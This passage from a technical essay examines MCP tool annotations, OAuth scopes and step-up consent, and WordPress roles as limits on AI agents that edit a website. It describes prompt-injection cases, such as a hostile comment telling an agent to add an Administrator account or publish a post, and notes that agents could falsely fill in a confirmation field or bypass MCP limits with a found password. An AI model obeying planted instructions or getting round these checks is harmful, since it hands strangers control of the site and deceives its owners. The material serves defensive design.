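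A tool's label is also the same for every call, so a tool that does several things must carry the label for its most dangerous action. In *SEP-1862*, Sam Morrow of GitHub (SamMorrowDrums, 2025) gives the example of a `manage_files` tool that must be labelled destructive even when it only reads. Users then see needless warnings, and models may avoid the tool. He proposes a new request, `tools/resolve`, which a client would send before the call with the tool's name and intended arguments. The server would reply with a description for that use, so `update_post` could have one label for saving a draft and another for publishing.

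Morrow's problem extends to permissions. A GitHub tool that reads both public and private repositories has to request access to both, even for a user who only wants the public ones. The same problem arises if one website tool reads both published posts and embargoed drafts. `tools/resolve` could reduce needless warnings for tools that developers can't easily split. For a website's ordinary operations, separate tools seem better, because the owner can withhold one of them entirely and doesn't have to rely on the server's description of each call.

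### The dispute over untrusted hints

While the project was still reviewing the annotations, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a client could use a label it couldn't trust. He agreed that the information would be very useful if reliable. But a malicious server can label a file-deleting tool as read-only. Basil Hosmer went further and argued that clients should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, even a tool's display title.

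The project compromised by calling all the annotations hints, requiring clients to treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, and letting each client decide how much weight to give them. The documentation for MCP's Java SDK, Model Context Protocol's *Record Class McpSchema.ToolAnnotations*, is closer to Hosmer's position. It tells clients never to base decisions about tool use on annotations from an untrusted server.

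The defaults strengthen Hosmer's case. Every non-default value makes a tool look safer: read-only, not destructive, safe to repeat or closed to the outside world. A client that applies the defaults strictly therefore loses some convenience but no protection when it ignores an unknown server's hints. The argument is weaker for clients that don't apply them strictly, because an explicit warning from an unknown server may still lead those clients to ask a useful question.

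The editors of the example site are in an easier position because they can choose a server from a source they have reason to trust. That addresses dishonest labels but not mistaken ones. For example, a developer could in good faith have marked `migrate diff`, the Prisma command behind July's data loss, as read-only.

According to the blog post, "Hints inform decisions; contracts enforce them." If a label is useful only when it is true, the guarantee belongs in the authorization layer, the transport or the running system. Labeling a tool as one that publishes is a reasonable hint, because an editor who sees the label can look more closely. But a rule that an agent cannot publish has to be a contract, so the server or the content system must refuse the call whatever the label says. A program that enforces rules can still use a hint as one of several inputs.

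Even accurate labels on single tools miss some dangers that arise from combining tools. The post cites what the programmer Simon Willison calls the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. The agent in the GitHub demonstration had all three, which no label on a single tool could have shown. MCP increases this risk because users routinely combine tools from several servers in one session.

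### Where the proposals stand

Changing MCP's annotations requires a Specification Enhancement Proposal, or SEP. The March blog post listed five SEPs that would add annotations or something close to them. The most relevant to a website is SEP-1913, written by people at GitHub and OpenAI, which would also label the data that tools return. According to Dumbris, a session's sensitivity could rise under this scheme but never fall. Once the agent had read an embargoed draft, a client could therefore block public edits for the rest of the session, provided that the server had labelled the draft correctly. Kapil Sharma of Microsoft (kapil8811) has submitted trial code for SEP-1913 in *added initial scaffolding files with python ref SDK*.

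A Tool Annotations Interest Group, facilitated by Morrow and Robert Reichel of OpenAI, now considers these ideas together. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, dated 20 April 2026, mentions six proposals but lists only four, all drafts: `tools/resolve`, SEP-1913, a broader set of annotations, and a proposal on which models suit a tool. The charter leaves open whether labels should change between calls and whether a few well-defined hints would work better than a larger vocabulary. The group can only make recommendations, because Model Context Protocol rules make the output of interest groups non-binding.

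By late November 2026, the Model Context Protocol index listed none of the annotation proposals as final. The project's roadmap, updated on 16 November, doesn't include work on the four hints (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Its "primitive annotations" item instead concerns labels for a piece of content's audience and priority. The maintainers may drop those labels if nobody uses them. Proposals outside the roadmap's priorities wait longer and must meet a higher standard.

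The older drafts remain valid, but any without the right kind of sponsor needs a new one before its next formal review. Model Context Protocol's *SEP Guidelines* require the sponsor to be a working group or, exceptionally, the core maintainers. An interest group can't sponsor a proposal, but it can start a working group that does. The next version of the specification is due on 30 March 2027, and every proposal in it must be final by mid-January, according to the Model Context Protocol announcement of the new release schedule. A standard label for "this makes something public" is therefore unlikely to arrive in that version.

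## Granting access through MCP scopes and tokens

When an agent reaches a website over the internet, the server usually decides whether to refuse a call by checking the agent's access token and the scopes attached to it. A scope is a named permission, such as `drafts:write`. MCP does not prescribe scope names for websites, so all the names used for the example site are invented.

MCP takes its authorization procedure from OAuth, the standards behind the pages that ask whether an app may use your account. Since June 2025, clients have had to name the server they want a token for. The November 2025 revision let servers request further scopes as needed. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists the changes made on 28 July 2026, which are mostly stricter checks on who issued what. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, points out that none of these checks is new to OAuth,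 so organisations already have experience with them.

The July revision of the Model Context Protocol was still current in mid-November 2026. The draft of changes since July contains only one that affects authorization, a reference to a newer text on how clients identify themselves.

### From a refused request to a token

Suppose an editor connects a chat application to the example site's MCP server for the first time. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* sets out this sequence:

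1. The client sends a request without a token. The server replies with status 401, "Unauthorized", and a header that gives the address of its metadata document. The header should also list the scopes the client needs.
2. The client reads the metadata document, which names the authorization server for this site. It then fetches the authorization server's own metadata to find the addresses for logging in and collecting tokens.
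3. The client identifies itself. The preferred identifier is now a web address where the authorization server can read the client's name and the addresses at which it may receive replies. The July revision deprecated the older method, in which each new client registers itself automatically.
4. The client opens the login page in a browser. Its request lists the scopes it wants and the MCP server it wants to use. The editor logs in and consents.
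5. The authorization server sends the browser back to the client with a short code, which the client exchanges for an access token.
6. The client repeats its original request, now with the token.

Two checks protect the code in transit. Before opening the browser, the client generates a secret and sends only a hash of it. The client must reveal the secret to redeem the code, so someone who intercepts only the code can't use it. The client also records which authorization server it expects a reply from and compares this with the identifier in the reply. This protects clients that deal with many authorization servers, since a malicious one could try to collect a code that an honest one issued. If an honest server neither sends an identifier nor advertises that it does, the client proceeds without the comparison.

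Both checks keep unauthorized parties from obtaining the grant, but they don't affect what the agent does with a token that the editor willingly gave it.

### Saving a draft, message by message

In the messages below, dots stand for web addresses, long random strings and the rest of a text. The editor first asks the agent to find drafts that mention the old opening hours. The client has no token yet, so the server replies:

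```http
HTTP/1.1 401 Unauthorized
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer resource_metadata="...",
                         scope="posts:read drafts:read"
```

The client requests these two scopes, the editor consents, and the agent finds the old hours in draft 431. The editor asks for a correction. The client sends the call with its read-only token:

```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Host: mcp.site.example
Authorization: Bearer ...
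Accept: application/json, text/event-stream
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: save_draft
Content-Type: application/json

{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "save_draft",
    "arguments": {
      "post_id": 431,
      "content": "The office is open until 18:00 ..."
    },
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
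      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {}
    }
  }
}
```

The token is genuine, but it doesn't cover writing. The server saves nothing and names the missing scope:

```http
HTTP/1.1 403 Forbidden
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="insufficient_scope",
                         scope="drafts:write",
                         resource_metadata="...",
                         error_description="Saving a draft needs drafts:write"
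```

The client now begins step-up authorization, the procedure for requesting further scopes after such a refusal. It adds the missing scope to those it requested before and opens the browser again. In the request, `%3A` stands for a colon and `%20` for a space, and the line breaks are only for legibility:

```http
GET /authorize?response_type=code
    &client_id=...
    &redirect_uri=...
    &scope=posts%3Aread%20drafts%3Aread%20drafts%3Awrite
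    &resource=...
    &code_challenge=...
    &code_challenge_method=S256
    &state=... HTTP/1.1
Host: login.site.example
```

If the editor consents, the client receives a new code and exchanges it for a token with all three scopes. It then sends the `save_draft` call again, with the new token and a new request number. This time the server saves the text:

```http
HTTP/1.1 200 OK
Content-Type: application/json

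{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 8,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "content": [
      { "type": "text", "text": "Draft 431 saved." }
    ]
  }
}
```

If the editor declines, the client should give up after a few attempts and treat the refusal as permanent.

This exchange works only if the server lists `save_draft` before the client has permission to use it. If the server hides tools that the current token doesn't cover, the model won't call `save_draft`, so no call fails and step-up never starts. A site's owner has to decide whether to list or hide each tool. Hiding makes sense for operations that the agent should never perform, such as adding a user.

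### One token for one server

The `resource` parameter in the browser request contains the MCP server's address. The authorization server records this address in the token as its audience, meaning the one server that should accept it. The website's MCP server must reject any token with a different audience.

Suppose the editor also connects the chat application to a photo library whose MCP server is malicious. Without audience checks, the library's operator could take the token that the client sends to the library and try it on the website, which might accept it if the website and the library trusted the same authorization server. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* notes that the `resource` parameter protects tokens only when the authorization server supports it. Clients must send the parameter regardless, and MCP servers must verify in some way that each token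 was meant for them.

Audience binding doesn't help if someone steals a token issued for the website itself, since anyone who holds that token can use it there. Short token lifetimes limit the damage. According to the Model Context Protocol roadmap, the maintainers want to finalize a way for a client to prove it holds a key tied to the token, so that a copied token would be useless without the key.

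MCP bans token forwarding for practical reasons as well as to prevent the confused deputy problem. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns that if clients could use the content system's own tokens, they could connect to it directly and bypass the MCP server's rate limits and input checks. The content system's logs could also record the wrong party as the source of a change. The MCP server instead uses its own credential, which belongs to an account whose role separately limits what the agent can do.

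That second credential creates another vulnerability when the website runs on a hosting company's platform. The MCP server may use the same fixed identity with the host's login system for all its clients. After the editor has consented once, the host may leave a cookie in the browser and skip the consent page next time. An attacker can then register their own client with the MCP server and send the editor a link. When the editor clicks it, the host sees the cookie and skips the consent page, and the authorization code for the editor's access goes to the attacker. To prevent this, the MCP server must show its own consent page for each new client before it forwards anyone to the host. The page must show the client's name, the scopes and the address that will receive the code.

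### How a token's authority grows

Until July, it was unclear whether a client should add new scopes to its old ones or replace them. In *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization*, Soormally describes a test at his company, WunderGraph, which gave each tool its own scope and used an example client from MCP's official TypeScript kit. The client could read employee records, but when it tried to change one, the server required `employees:write`. The client requested only that scope and so lost `employees:read`, which the next request needed. It then requested `employees:read`, lost `employees:write`, and repeated this endlessly, opening the browser each time.

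Under the specification at the time, servers were expected to repeat a client's existing scopes in each challenge. Soormally objected that this forced servers to keep track of clients, and proposed that clients combine the scopes instead. The July revision adopted this approach, with the client requesting the union of its earlier scopes and the new ones.

The union rule ends the loop, but it also means a token's authority only grows. The example site's agent needs two read scopes and five write scopes: `drafts:write`, `images:write`, `posts:write` (for published posts and pages), `posts:publish` and `tags:delete`. If the agent starts with the read scopes and steps up whenever a call fails, the editor sees five more consent pages in the first week, and by the end of that week the token has all seven scopes. From then on, the agent makes its 100 weekly changes to image descriptions with a token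 that also allows it to publish posts and delete tags, and the editor sees no more consent pages while the grant lasts. The agent uses `tags:delete` for 1 write in 120 but has it for all of them, and also while it reads strangers' comments.

The step-up procedure starts from the scopes a client previously *requested*, which may include some the user didn't grant. If an editor consents to drafting but turns down publishing, a client that follows the procedure literally will ask for `posts:publish` again the next time it needs another scope. Clients can reduce this problem by following the official advice to remember recently denied scopes.

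The procedure has no step for dropping a scope. OAuth does allow a client to ask for fewer permissions when it renews a token, so a careful client could give up `tags:delete` once the tag is gone. But the user's original consent would still stand, and the client could ask for the scope again at the next renewal. The authorization server can set a firmer limit by never issuing certain scopes to the agent. If it withheld `posts:publish` and `tags:delete`, the three editors would have to do 3 of the 120 weekly writes themselves, which seems like little extra work.

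A scope also doesn't show that anyone approves of a particular call. WorkOS's *MCP* (2026) gives the example of an agent that calls a tool to delete a production database three hours after the user granted it a sufficient scope. The server has no standard way to check whether the user is still there. An OAuth extension lets a server demand a more recent login, but MCP hasn't adopted it. WorkOS sells a product that fills this gap, but its claim is easy to confirm because the extension is missing from the specification's list of standards. Requesting more scopes would widen the agent's authority when nobody may be watching, so approval of a single call needs a separate mechanism.

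Even when step-up brings up a consent page, the page shows little about why the agent made the request. If a hostile comment leads the agent to call `publish_post`, the editor sees a familiar application requesting permission to publish, with no sign that a stranger prompted it. OAuth can establish only that a grant is valid. Dissanayaka describes step-up as OAuth designed for human clicks but applied to an autonomous caller, and argues that the agent's own software must check whether the request matches what the user wanted.

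Some clients have handled step-up badly or not at all. In February 2026, a user of the coding tool Cursor reported in *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope* (2026) that it had no way to grant a missing scope during a session. The user had to log out and repeat the whole consent procedure, which gives anyone in that position a reason to grant every scope at the start next time. One report doesn't show how common this was, and it predates the July revision, which Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) describes as still being rolled out across Claude products.

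### Keeping the first request small

The scopes a client first requests depend mainly on the server. If the server's 401 reply lists scopes, the client should request those. Otherwise, it requests everything in `scopes_supported`, a list in the server's metadata document. According to the specification, this list is meant to contain only the scopes needed for basic use, but a developer could easily take the name to mean every scope the server supports. On the example site, a list of every scope might include `users:admin`, which the agent would then request on its first day although none of its 120 weekly writes needs it.

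The official defence of this fallback is that a general-purpose client can't know what a particular server's scopes mean, so the authorization server and the user should decide at the consent stage. This is consistent with least privilege only if one of them removes the unneeded scopes. The same Model Context Protocol guide warns that users abandon consent pages with too many scopes, and those who continue presumably approve the whole list.

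The guide recommends starting with a small set of low-risk scopes for reading and for discovering tools, then adding others when a call needs them. The authorization server may grant less than the client requested. The MCP server should accept the narrower token and log each increase in scope. The guide recommends starting small mainly because a stolen token with every scope lets the thief use any tool immediately, and revoking it interrupts all of the agent's work. A catch-all scope also makes the logs less informative, because it doesn't show which operation the user intended.

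The guide lists six common mistakes, which could look like this on the example site:

| Mistake | Example |
|---|---|
| Publishing every scope in `scopes_supported` | A client that only wants to read posts also requests `users:admin` |
| Using wildcard or catch-all scopes | `site:*` covers both reading a post and adding an administrator |
| Bundling unrelated privileges to avoid later prompts | A request to save a draft also brings permission to delete tags |
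| Returning the whole catalogue in every challenge | A refused image description leads to a request for all seven scopes |
| Changing what a scope means without a new version | `drafts:write` begins to cover scheduling, so old grants now allow publication |
| Treating the scopes in a token as sufficient | The server sees `posts:write` and lets a freelancer's agent edit any page |

The advice is less clear on how much to request at each step. It calls for precise challenges, then describes three approaches. The "minimum" approach names only the scopes needed for the refused call. The "recommended" approach adds related scopes that are often used with them, and the "extended" approach also adds scopes the client will probably need soon. The extended approach is hard to distinguish from the third mistake in the table. Both the recommended and extended approaches fit poorly with the specification,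 which describes the scopes in a 403 reply as the minimum for the operation.

On the example site, precise challenges would produce five further consent pages in the first week. Adding `posts:publish` to the challenge for `drafts:write` would save one page, and requesting all five write scopes at once would save four. But bundling drafting with publishing would undo the separation between `save_draft` and `publish_post`, even though the two go together in an editor's work and a server's developer could claim that the bundle follows the recommended approach. A safer rule is to bundle only scopes with the same consequences, such as reading drafts and saving them, and to keep publication and deletion separate. Under the union rule, the extra pages appear only in the first week, so a larger bundle would add little convenience.

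### Why `posts:write` can't single out one post

To correct the opening hours, the agent needs to edit page 12, but the scope `posts:write` also lets it edit all 400 published posts, because a scope is a fixed name that cannot specify a page. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell (2023) explain in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* that scopes are adequate for access such as reading a user's profile, but not for write access to one particular file or a payment of 45 euros to one merchant.

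Their remedy is a new parameter, `authorization_details`, which contains structured data instead of a list of names. A request for the contact page could look like this, with an invented type:

```json
[
  {
    "type": "site_content",
    "actions": ["edit"],
    "identifier": "page-12"
  }
]
```

The consent page could then name the contact page, and the server could refuse edits to any other page. The type's designer may define further fields, so a permission to publish could include the number of the revision that an editor has reviewed. Each entry grants every combination of its actions and data types, so an entry with the actions "read" and "write" and the data types "drafts" and "pages" grants all four combinations. A client that should only read pages and write drafts needs two entries.

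MCP clients can't rely on rich authorization requests today, because these aren't among the standards on which MCP builds, and the 403 challenge has a field for scopes but none for structured details. A general-purpose client wouldn't support the `site_content` type, and an authorization server must refuse any type it doesn't recognise. There is also no standard way to tell whether one such request covers more access than another, which would help an authorization server decide whether to skip a consent page. A site that controls the client, the authorization server and the MCP server could define its own type, but this wouldn't work for an editor who uses an ordinary chat application.

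One workaround is to use a separate scope for each page. MCP lets a server determine the required scopes from a call's arguments, without listing them all in advance. If an agent tried to edit page 12, the server could respond with a challenge for `posts:write:12`, provided the authorization server can issue such a scope. These scopes would also accumulate under the union rule, so an agent making 5 edits a week could gain permission to edit as many as 260 posts and pages in a year.

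Either method also means more consent requests for editors. They may tolerate five consent pages a week for published edits, but they would not tolerate a hundred for image descriptions, and they would give little attention to a single page listing a hundred images. It is probably more practical to define broad scopes by kind of operation and have the server check every call against a rule about which post the agent may edit. A draft from the OpenID Foundation (2026), a standards body for online identity, covers such checks on MCP tools. It assumes that the checks need capabilities OAuth does not provide, including verification of both the agent's identity and the user's.

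### Servers outside the flow

Authorization is optional in MCP, so a server can omit all of these protections. A server on the public internet that doesn't require a token still conforms to the protocol. If it also connects to the content system with an administrator's account, anyone who finds its address can edit the website.

A local server is a program that the host starts on the editor's own computer and communicates with through standard input and output (stdio). The Model Context Protocol specification advises these servers not to use the OAuth procedure and to take their credentials from the environment instead, meaning the settings they receive at startup. In practice, an editor might paste a password or key for the content system into a configuration file.

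Such a server involves no 401 reply, consent page or MCP scope check. From the first call, the agent can do whatever the key and the server's tools allow. The same editor might have to approve `drafts:write` on a remote server and find that a local server for the same website can publish immediately. The key also stays on the disk, like the token the agent found at PocketOS. The simplest protection is to create a separate key for the agent in the content system, with only the rights the work requires.

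### Letting the organisation decide

In the ordinary flow, each of the example site's three editors decides separately what an agent may do. Enterprise-managed authorization, an optional extension to MCP, moves that decision to the organisation's identity provider, the service that already manages staff logins. According to the Model Context Protocol blog, the extension is stable and users' servers are already connected when they first log in.

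The editor logs in to the chat application through the identity provider. The application sends the provider proof of that login and asks for access to the website's MCP server. The provider checks the organisation's policy and, if the policy allows it, issues a signed statement addressed to the website's authorization server. The application presents the statement there and receives an ordinary access token for the MCP server, without the editor seeing a consent page for the website.

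An administrator could use this to allow all three editors' agents `drafts:write` and none of them `posts:publish`. That is more reliable than relying on each editor to read a list of scopes, and it lets the administrator see which MCP servers the staff are using. But one careless policy would give all three agents too much access at once. If the policy permits a wider scope, a step-up could also succeed without anyone noticing. The identity provider controls only whether a token is allowed, so it cannot monitor the individual edits that follow.

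A site with three editors may not have an identity provider, in which case the extension offers it little. The extension also doesn't settle how to handle agents that work without a user present. According to the Model Context Protocol roadmap announcement of August 2026, more and more callers are agents that run in the cloud, and some delegate part of their work to other agents, which should receive narrower authority. The maintainers plan a standard method for this, based on the same kind of signed statement. For now, an agent that delegates the image descriptions has no standard MCP method for passing on only `images:write`.

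## Accounts and roles inside the content system

The MCP server accepts a call if its token has the right scopes. As the last check before any change, the content system looks up the account behind the call and tests whether its role allows the operation. If an editor has pasted a key into a local server's configuration, there may be no scopes, and the role is then the strongest remaining limit.

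### What each WordPress role allows

WordPress divides permission into capabilities. For example, `edit_posts` lets an account write posts, and `manage_options` lets it change the site's settings. A role is a named set of capabilities. In general, Contributors draft, Editors publish and Administrators change settings, but permission to edit a post can also depend on who owns it. WordPress' *Merge Proposal* (2026) explains that an Author can usually edit their own posts but not other people's. Likewise, a Contributor can usually edit only their own drafts.

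Suppose the example site gives its agent an account of its own. The three editors wrote all the posts and drafts and uploaded all the images, so the agent's account owns nothing. Each role below includes the rights of the roles above it:

| Role | What it adds | Agent's weekly writes it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Contributor | Write and edit its own drafts | 0 of 120 |
| Author | Upload files; publish and edit its own posts | 0 of 120 |
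| Editor | Edit, publish and delete anyone's posts and pages; manage tags; moderate comments | 120 of 120 |
| Administrator | Change settings, user accounts, themes and plug-ins | 120 of 120 |

The standard roles therefore allow either none of the agent's present work or all of it. A Contributor account would be useless to the example site's agent, which mostly maintains other people's material. It would suit an agent that writes new posts, since that agent could draft them and leave publication to an editor.

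Ownership also affects which drafts an account can read. In WordPress, opening someone else's draft normally requires the right to edit it. A Contributor account couldn't open the 10 embargoed drafts and so couldn't leak them, but an Editor account could read all 10. An MCP server can offer a separate `drafts:read` scope, but WordPress has no matching capability, so the account behind that scope must also be able to edit the drafts.

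The site's owner can fill the gap with a custom role. WordPress has no dashboard screen for creating one, but a plug-in or a few lines of code will do it:

```php
add_role( 'agent_drafts', 'Agent (drafts)', array(
    'read'              => true,
    'edit_posts'        => true,
    'edit_others_posts' => true,
) );
```

This role can edit anyone's draft posts. WordPress stores an uploaded image as a kind of post, so the role can also change image descriptions. Editing a published post also requires the `edit_published_posts` capability, and publishing or scheduling a post requires `publish_posts`. Without those two capabilities, the agent can make 112 of its 120 weekly writes, and the editors make the other 8. The role can still read and overwrite every draft, including the embargoed ones.

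Unlike the Editor role on an ordinary WordPress site, the custom role above also doesn't allow an agent to save unfiltered HTML, which can include scripts. If an agent with an Editor account follows instructions in a hostile comment and puts a script in a page, the script runs in the browser of anyone who opens that page. If that person is a logged-in Administrator, the script can use their login to create a new Administrator account. This is a version of Saltzer and Schroeder's O'Hara problem, because an Editor has no right to create accounts but can still cause one to be created. A site's owner can also turn off unfiltered HTML in the configuration file.

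### A borrowed account or the agent's own

With the official WordPress tools, "MCP clients act as logged-in WordPress users", according to the WordPress Developer Blog's *From Abilities to AI Agents* (2026). What the agent can do therefore depends mostly on which user it acts as.

The easiest choice is for each editor to connect the agent to their own account. The agent then can't exceed the rights of the person using it. If a freelancer with a Contributor account connects an agent, that agent can't edit the contact page either. But the agent also inherits every right the person has. If one of the three editors becomes an Administrator for a week to install a plug-in, that editor's agent becomes one too. WordPress looks up the role at each call, so this happens without a new consent page. The agent's changes also look like the person's own, which makes them harder to trace.

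An agent with its own account can have a role that fits its work, and its access doesn't change when someone's job does. The blog recommends a separate account, particularly in production, and advises creating a specific user or role with limited capabilities. But its sample configurations log in as `admin`, so a reader who copies them and changes only the web address gives the agent the most powerful account on the site.

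The main weakness of an agent account appears when several people share it. An agent with an Editor account becomes a confused deputy if a freelancer who isn't allowed to publish can tell it to publish a post. Integration platforms can create the same problem. Workato tells customers to connect its *WordPress Content Operations MCP server* with an account that has "at least an Editor or Administrator role". Anyone who can use that connection then has at least an Editor's permissions, unless Workato or the customer adds a check on the person behind each call.

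The safest arrangement would allow an operation only if both the person's role and the agent's role permit it. WordPress doesn't combine two accounts like this. A small site can get close by giving the agent a limited account and letting only people with at least the same rights use the agent. On the example site, all three editors could share an agent with the custom drafting role, but the freelancer could not use it.

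### When an Administrator connects the agent

Suppose the example site's owner, who is an Administrator, connects the agent to write the image descriptions. The agent could then also change the site's settings, create user accounts and install plug-ins, none of which its weekly work requires. A plug-in runs new code on the site, and that code can read or change anything in the database regardless of roles.

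WordPress.com, the hosted service, already has tools for some of this. Scalekit's *WordPress MCP* lists tools for managing a site's collaborators, plug-ins, menus, themes and site-level settings. Anthropic's *WordPress*, the December 2026 listing of the connector for Claude users, also includes tools that detach a domain from a site, change where a domain forwards visitors, and change the account's currency. Someone who thinks of the agent as a writing assistant may not expect it to be able to detach the site's domain.

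A stranger could post a comment instructing AI assistants to add a collaborator with the stranger's e-mail address and the Administrator role. If an Administrator's agent complies, the stranger gets an account that keeps working after the agent's token expires, which could do more damage than the false phone number in the earlier example. An Editor's agent that read the same comment could not add anyone, because the Editor role doesn't include managing users.

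On self-hosted sites, many connections use an Application Password, which WordPress generates so that a program can log in without the user's normal password. *Agent Abilities for MCP*, the page of a third-party plug-in, warns that such a password is valid for the whole site and that only the user's role limits it. The plug-in's list of permitted operations applies only to calls through its MCP endpoint, so an agent that finds the password in a configuration file could bypass the list by sending requests straight to WordPress's ordinary web API. With an Administrator's Application Password, the agent could create users and install plug-ins that way, even if the MCP server offered only `save_draft`.

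A local connection can restrict the agent even less. The blog's sample configuration starts the server with a command that names the WordPress user to log in as and includes no password, so an agent that can run commands on that computer could presumably start a second copy as a different user. Anyone who runs such an agent on the same machine as the website should treat it as having an Administrator's access, whatever account the configuration names.

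### What WordPress.com enforces

The 19 write operations that WordPress.com added in March cover posts, pages, comments, categories, tags and media, as webhosting.today reports. According to the company's press release, *Claude, ChatGPT, Cursor, and Other AI Agents Can Now Take Direct Action* (2026), nothing is enabled by default, and users choose which capabilities to enable for each site.

If the editors can switch each operation on or off separately, they could remove most of the access the example site's agent doesn't need. Its work requires only four operations: updating posts, updating pages, updating media and deleting tags. The editors could leave the other 15 off, which would stop the agent from deleting posts or approving comments. Each person's account has its own switches, so all three editors would have to set them. A separate setting blocks MCP for everyone on a site.

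Even a separate switch for each operation wouldn't separate drafting from publishing. According to *WordPress.com MCP tools reference*, the operation that updates a post accepts a `status`, and `publish` is one of the permitted values. An agent with permission to correct draft 431 could therefore publish it with a call of roughly this form:

```json
{
  "wpcom_site": "site.example",
  "action": "execute",
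  "operation": "posts.update",
  "params": {
    "id": 431,
    "status": "publish",
    "user_confirmed": true
  }
}
```

The account's role can block this call. WordPress.com restricts its MCP tools by the user's role on the site, according to *Enable MCP tool access for AI agents*. Under the ordinary WordPress roles, an Editor can't change settings and a Contributor can't publish, so agents using those accounts can't either. An Editor can publish, so an Editor's agent could publish the draft.

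The call also contains the field `user_confirmed`. The reference tells the agent to describe each change, ask the user, and then include the answer in this field. The server can insist that the field is present, but the agent fills it in, so its presence doesn't prove that anyone answered. The March safeguards thus differ a good deal in strength:

| Safeguard | What the server can enforce | What depends on the agent |
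|---|---|---|
| Role | Refuse an operation outside the account's role | Nothing |
| Switch | Refuse an operation that is turned off | Nothing |
| Drafts by default | Save a new post as a draft if the call gives no status | Leaving the status out, or setting it to `draft` |
| Confirmation | Require the `user_confirmed` field | Asking the user and reporting the answer truthfully |
| Title shown before a deletion | Nothing | Fetching the title and displaying it |
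| Extra confirmation for permanent deletion | Require a further field, `confirm_permanent_delete` | Asking before filling it in |

The press release promised "explicit user confirmation at every step", but the server can't guarantee this on its own. A host's own approval dialog is a stronger check because it is code outside the model. By December, confirmation had become optional. Anthropic's listing says that users can choose whether the agent asks before every change or proceeds without asking. Users who choose the second option rely on the role, the switches and any checks the host adds.

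An editor can restore a post from the trash for a limited time, but can't restore a deleted tag. If the settings allow it, turning off tag deletion for the agent is the simplest protection for the example site. An editor would then have to delete tags by hand, one extra job a week, and the agent could not permanently delete any tag through these tools. Preventing the agent from publishing is harder because the 12 weekly draft edits use the same operation.

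### How self-hosted WordPress exposes abilities

A self-hosted WordPress site can offer narrower operations than WordPress.com does. WordPress 6.9 introduced the Abilities API, a standard way for the core software and plug-ins to describe what they can do. Each ability has a name, schemas for its input and output, and two callback functions. The permission callback decides whether the current user may proceed, and the execute callback performs the operation.

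WordPress.org's *MCP Adapter* (2026) is the official plug-in that turns abilities into MCP tools. It offers an ability to agents only if a developer has marked it public, and it runs the permission check against the logged-in user before anything executes. IlSoftware.it's *WordPress apre le sue funzioni agli agenti AI con MCP Adapter* explains that marking an ability public makes it visible over MCP but doesn't let just anyone run it. By default, the adapter also requires the caller to be logged in, and a developer can replace that test with a stricter one.

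This design avoids one form of the confused deputy problem. The adapter runs inside WordPress and acts as the user who connected, such as a freelancer, so it doesn't need a second, more powerful account.

The protection is only as good as the permission callback, though. WordPress's function for saving a post, `wp_update_post`, doesn't check the user's capabilities. The code that calls it has to do so. Suppose a developer writes an ability that edits any post and has its callback check `edit_posts`, one of the examples that both WordPress Developer Blog and IlSoftware.it give. Contributors have that capability, so the check passes. The execute callback then saves whatever post the agent named, and a Contributor's agent has changed the contact page. The developer should check the particular post instead:

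```php
'permission_callback' => function ( $input ) {
    $id = $input['post_id'];
    return 'draft' === get_post_status( $id )
        && current_user_can( 'edit_post', $id );
}
```

The singular capability `edit_post` takes ownership and publication status into account. The first condition adds a rule that no standard role contains, limiting even an Editor's agent to drafts when it uses this ability. A permission callback can therefore allow less than the user's role does, and a developer could write one that accepts only page 12. The blog also warns against using `__return_true`, a ready-made function that approves every request, for destructive operations such as deleting content. A role protects a site only if the content system's own checks are sound, and the flaws that WordPress patched in its core software in July 2026 showed that they can fail.

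The adapter's default server has another weakness. It gives agents three tools, which list the abilities, describe an ability, and execute whichever ability the agent names. The host receives the same tool name, `mcp-adapter-execute-ability`, whether the agent is reading the site's title or deleting a post. An editor who ticks "always allow" for that tool may have approved every public ability. This is a milder version of the problem with `run_api_request`, since each ability still has its own permission check. Developers can avoid it by creating a custom server with a list of abilities, each of which then appears as a separate tool.

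WordPress itself provides few abilities so far. Version 6.9 shipped with three, all read-only. The core team's July proposal for version 7.1 would add three more, for reading settings, content and users. Agents could see only the settings and content types that had been explicitly exposed to them, so a secret that the dashboard needs could stay hidden. The abilities would return stored text unchanged, because WordPress excludes protection against prompt injection from the proposal's scope.

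Two details in the proposal fit poorly with least privilege. The ability that reads settings requires `manage_options`, the same capability needed to change them, so an agent using it only to look up the site's title would have to connect as a user who can change settings. Writing would come in version 7.2 or later, and the planned `core/manage-content` could take an action such as `publish` or `move-to-trash` as an argument. WordPress argues that this matches how people think, since they click "publish" and don't think about changing a status field. But it puts a live write and a reversible deletion in a single tool. The permission callback can still allow one and not the other if it checks the action as well as the user.

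### The plan for version 7.3

On 28 October 2026, Jason Adams published a plan on the WordPress AI team's site to make connecting an agent much easier. A user would tell the agent which site to work on, follow a link, log in and approve access. Dubey (2026), in *WordPress 7.3 Agentic Web Plan*, describes it as a proposal with four parts, all aimed at version 7.3:

- The team would propose bringing MCP into the core software, either by merging the adapter or by bundling it.
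- Core would include a useful basic set of abilities for managing a site.
- Users would authorize agents through OAuth and would no longer have to create and share Application Passwords.
- A single process would cover finding the site, asking for access, doing the work and managing or revoking permissions.

The work in version 7.2 is preparatory, and for OAuth it consists of mapping the login steps, the architecture and the security questions. Inclusion in core still depends on "technical readiness, security, and the normal core review processes", and each part needs someone to lead it. Site owners therefore can't count on built-in OAuth in version 7.3.

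OAuth would be a clear improvement on Application Passwords, which people may paste into a chat in plain text. It would also narrow an agent's access, but only if its tokens carry less than the user's whole role. Otherwise, an agent connected by an Administrator would still have all of the Administrator's permissions. A token that an owner could limit to drafts would bring WordPress closer to what MCP scopes already allow. Easier connection also adds risk, because more people will connect agents, many of them from the account they already use, which on a small site is often the Administrator's.

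### Other content systems

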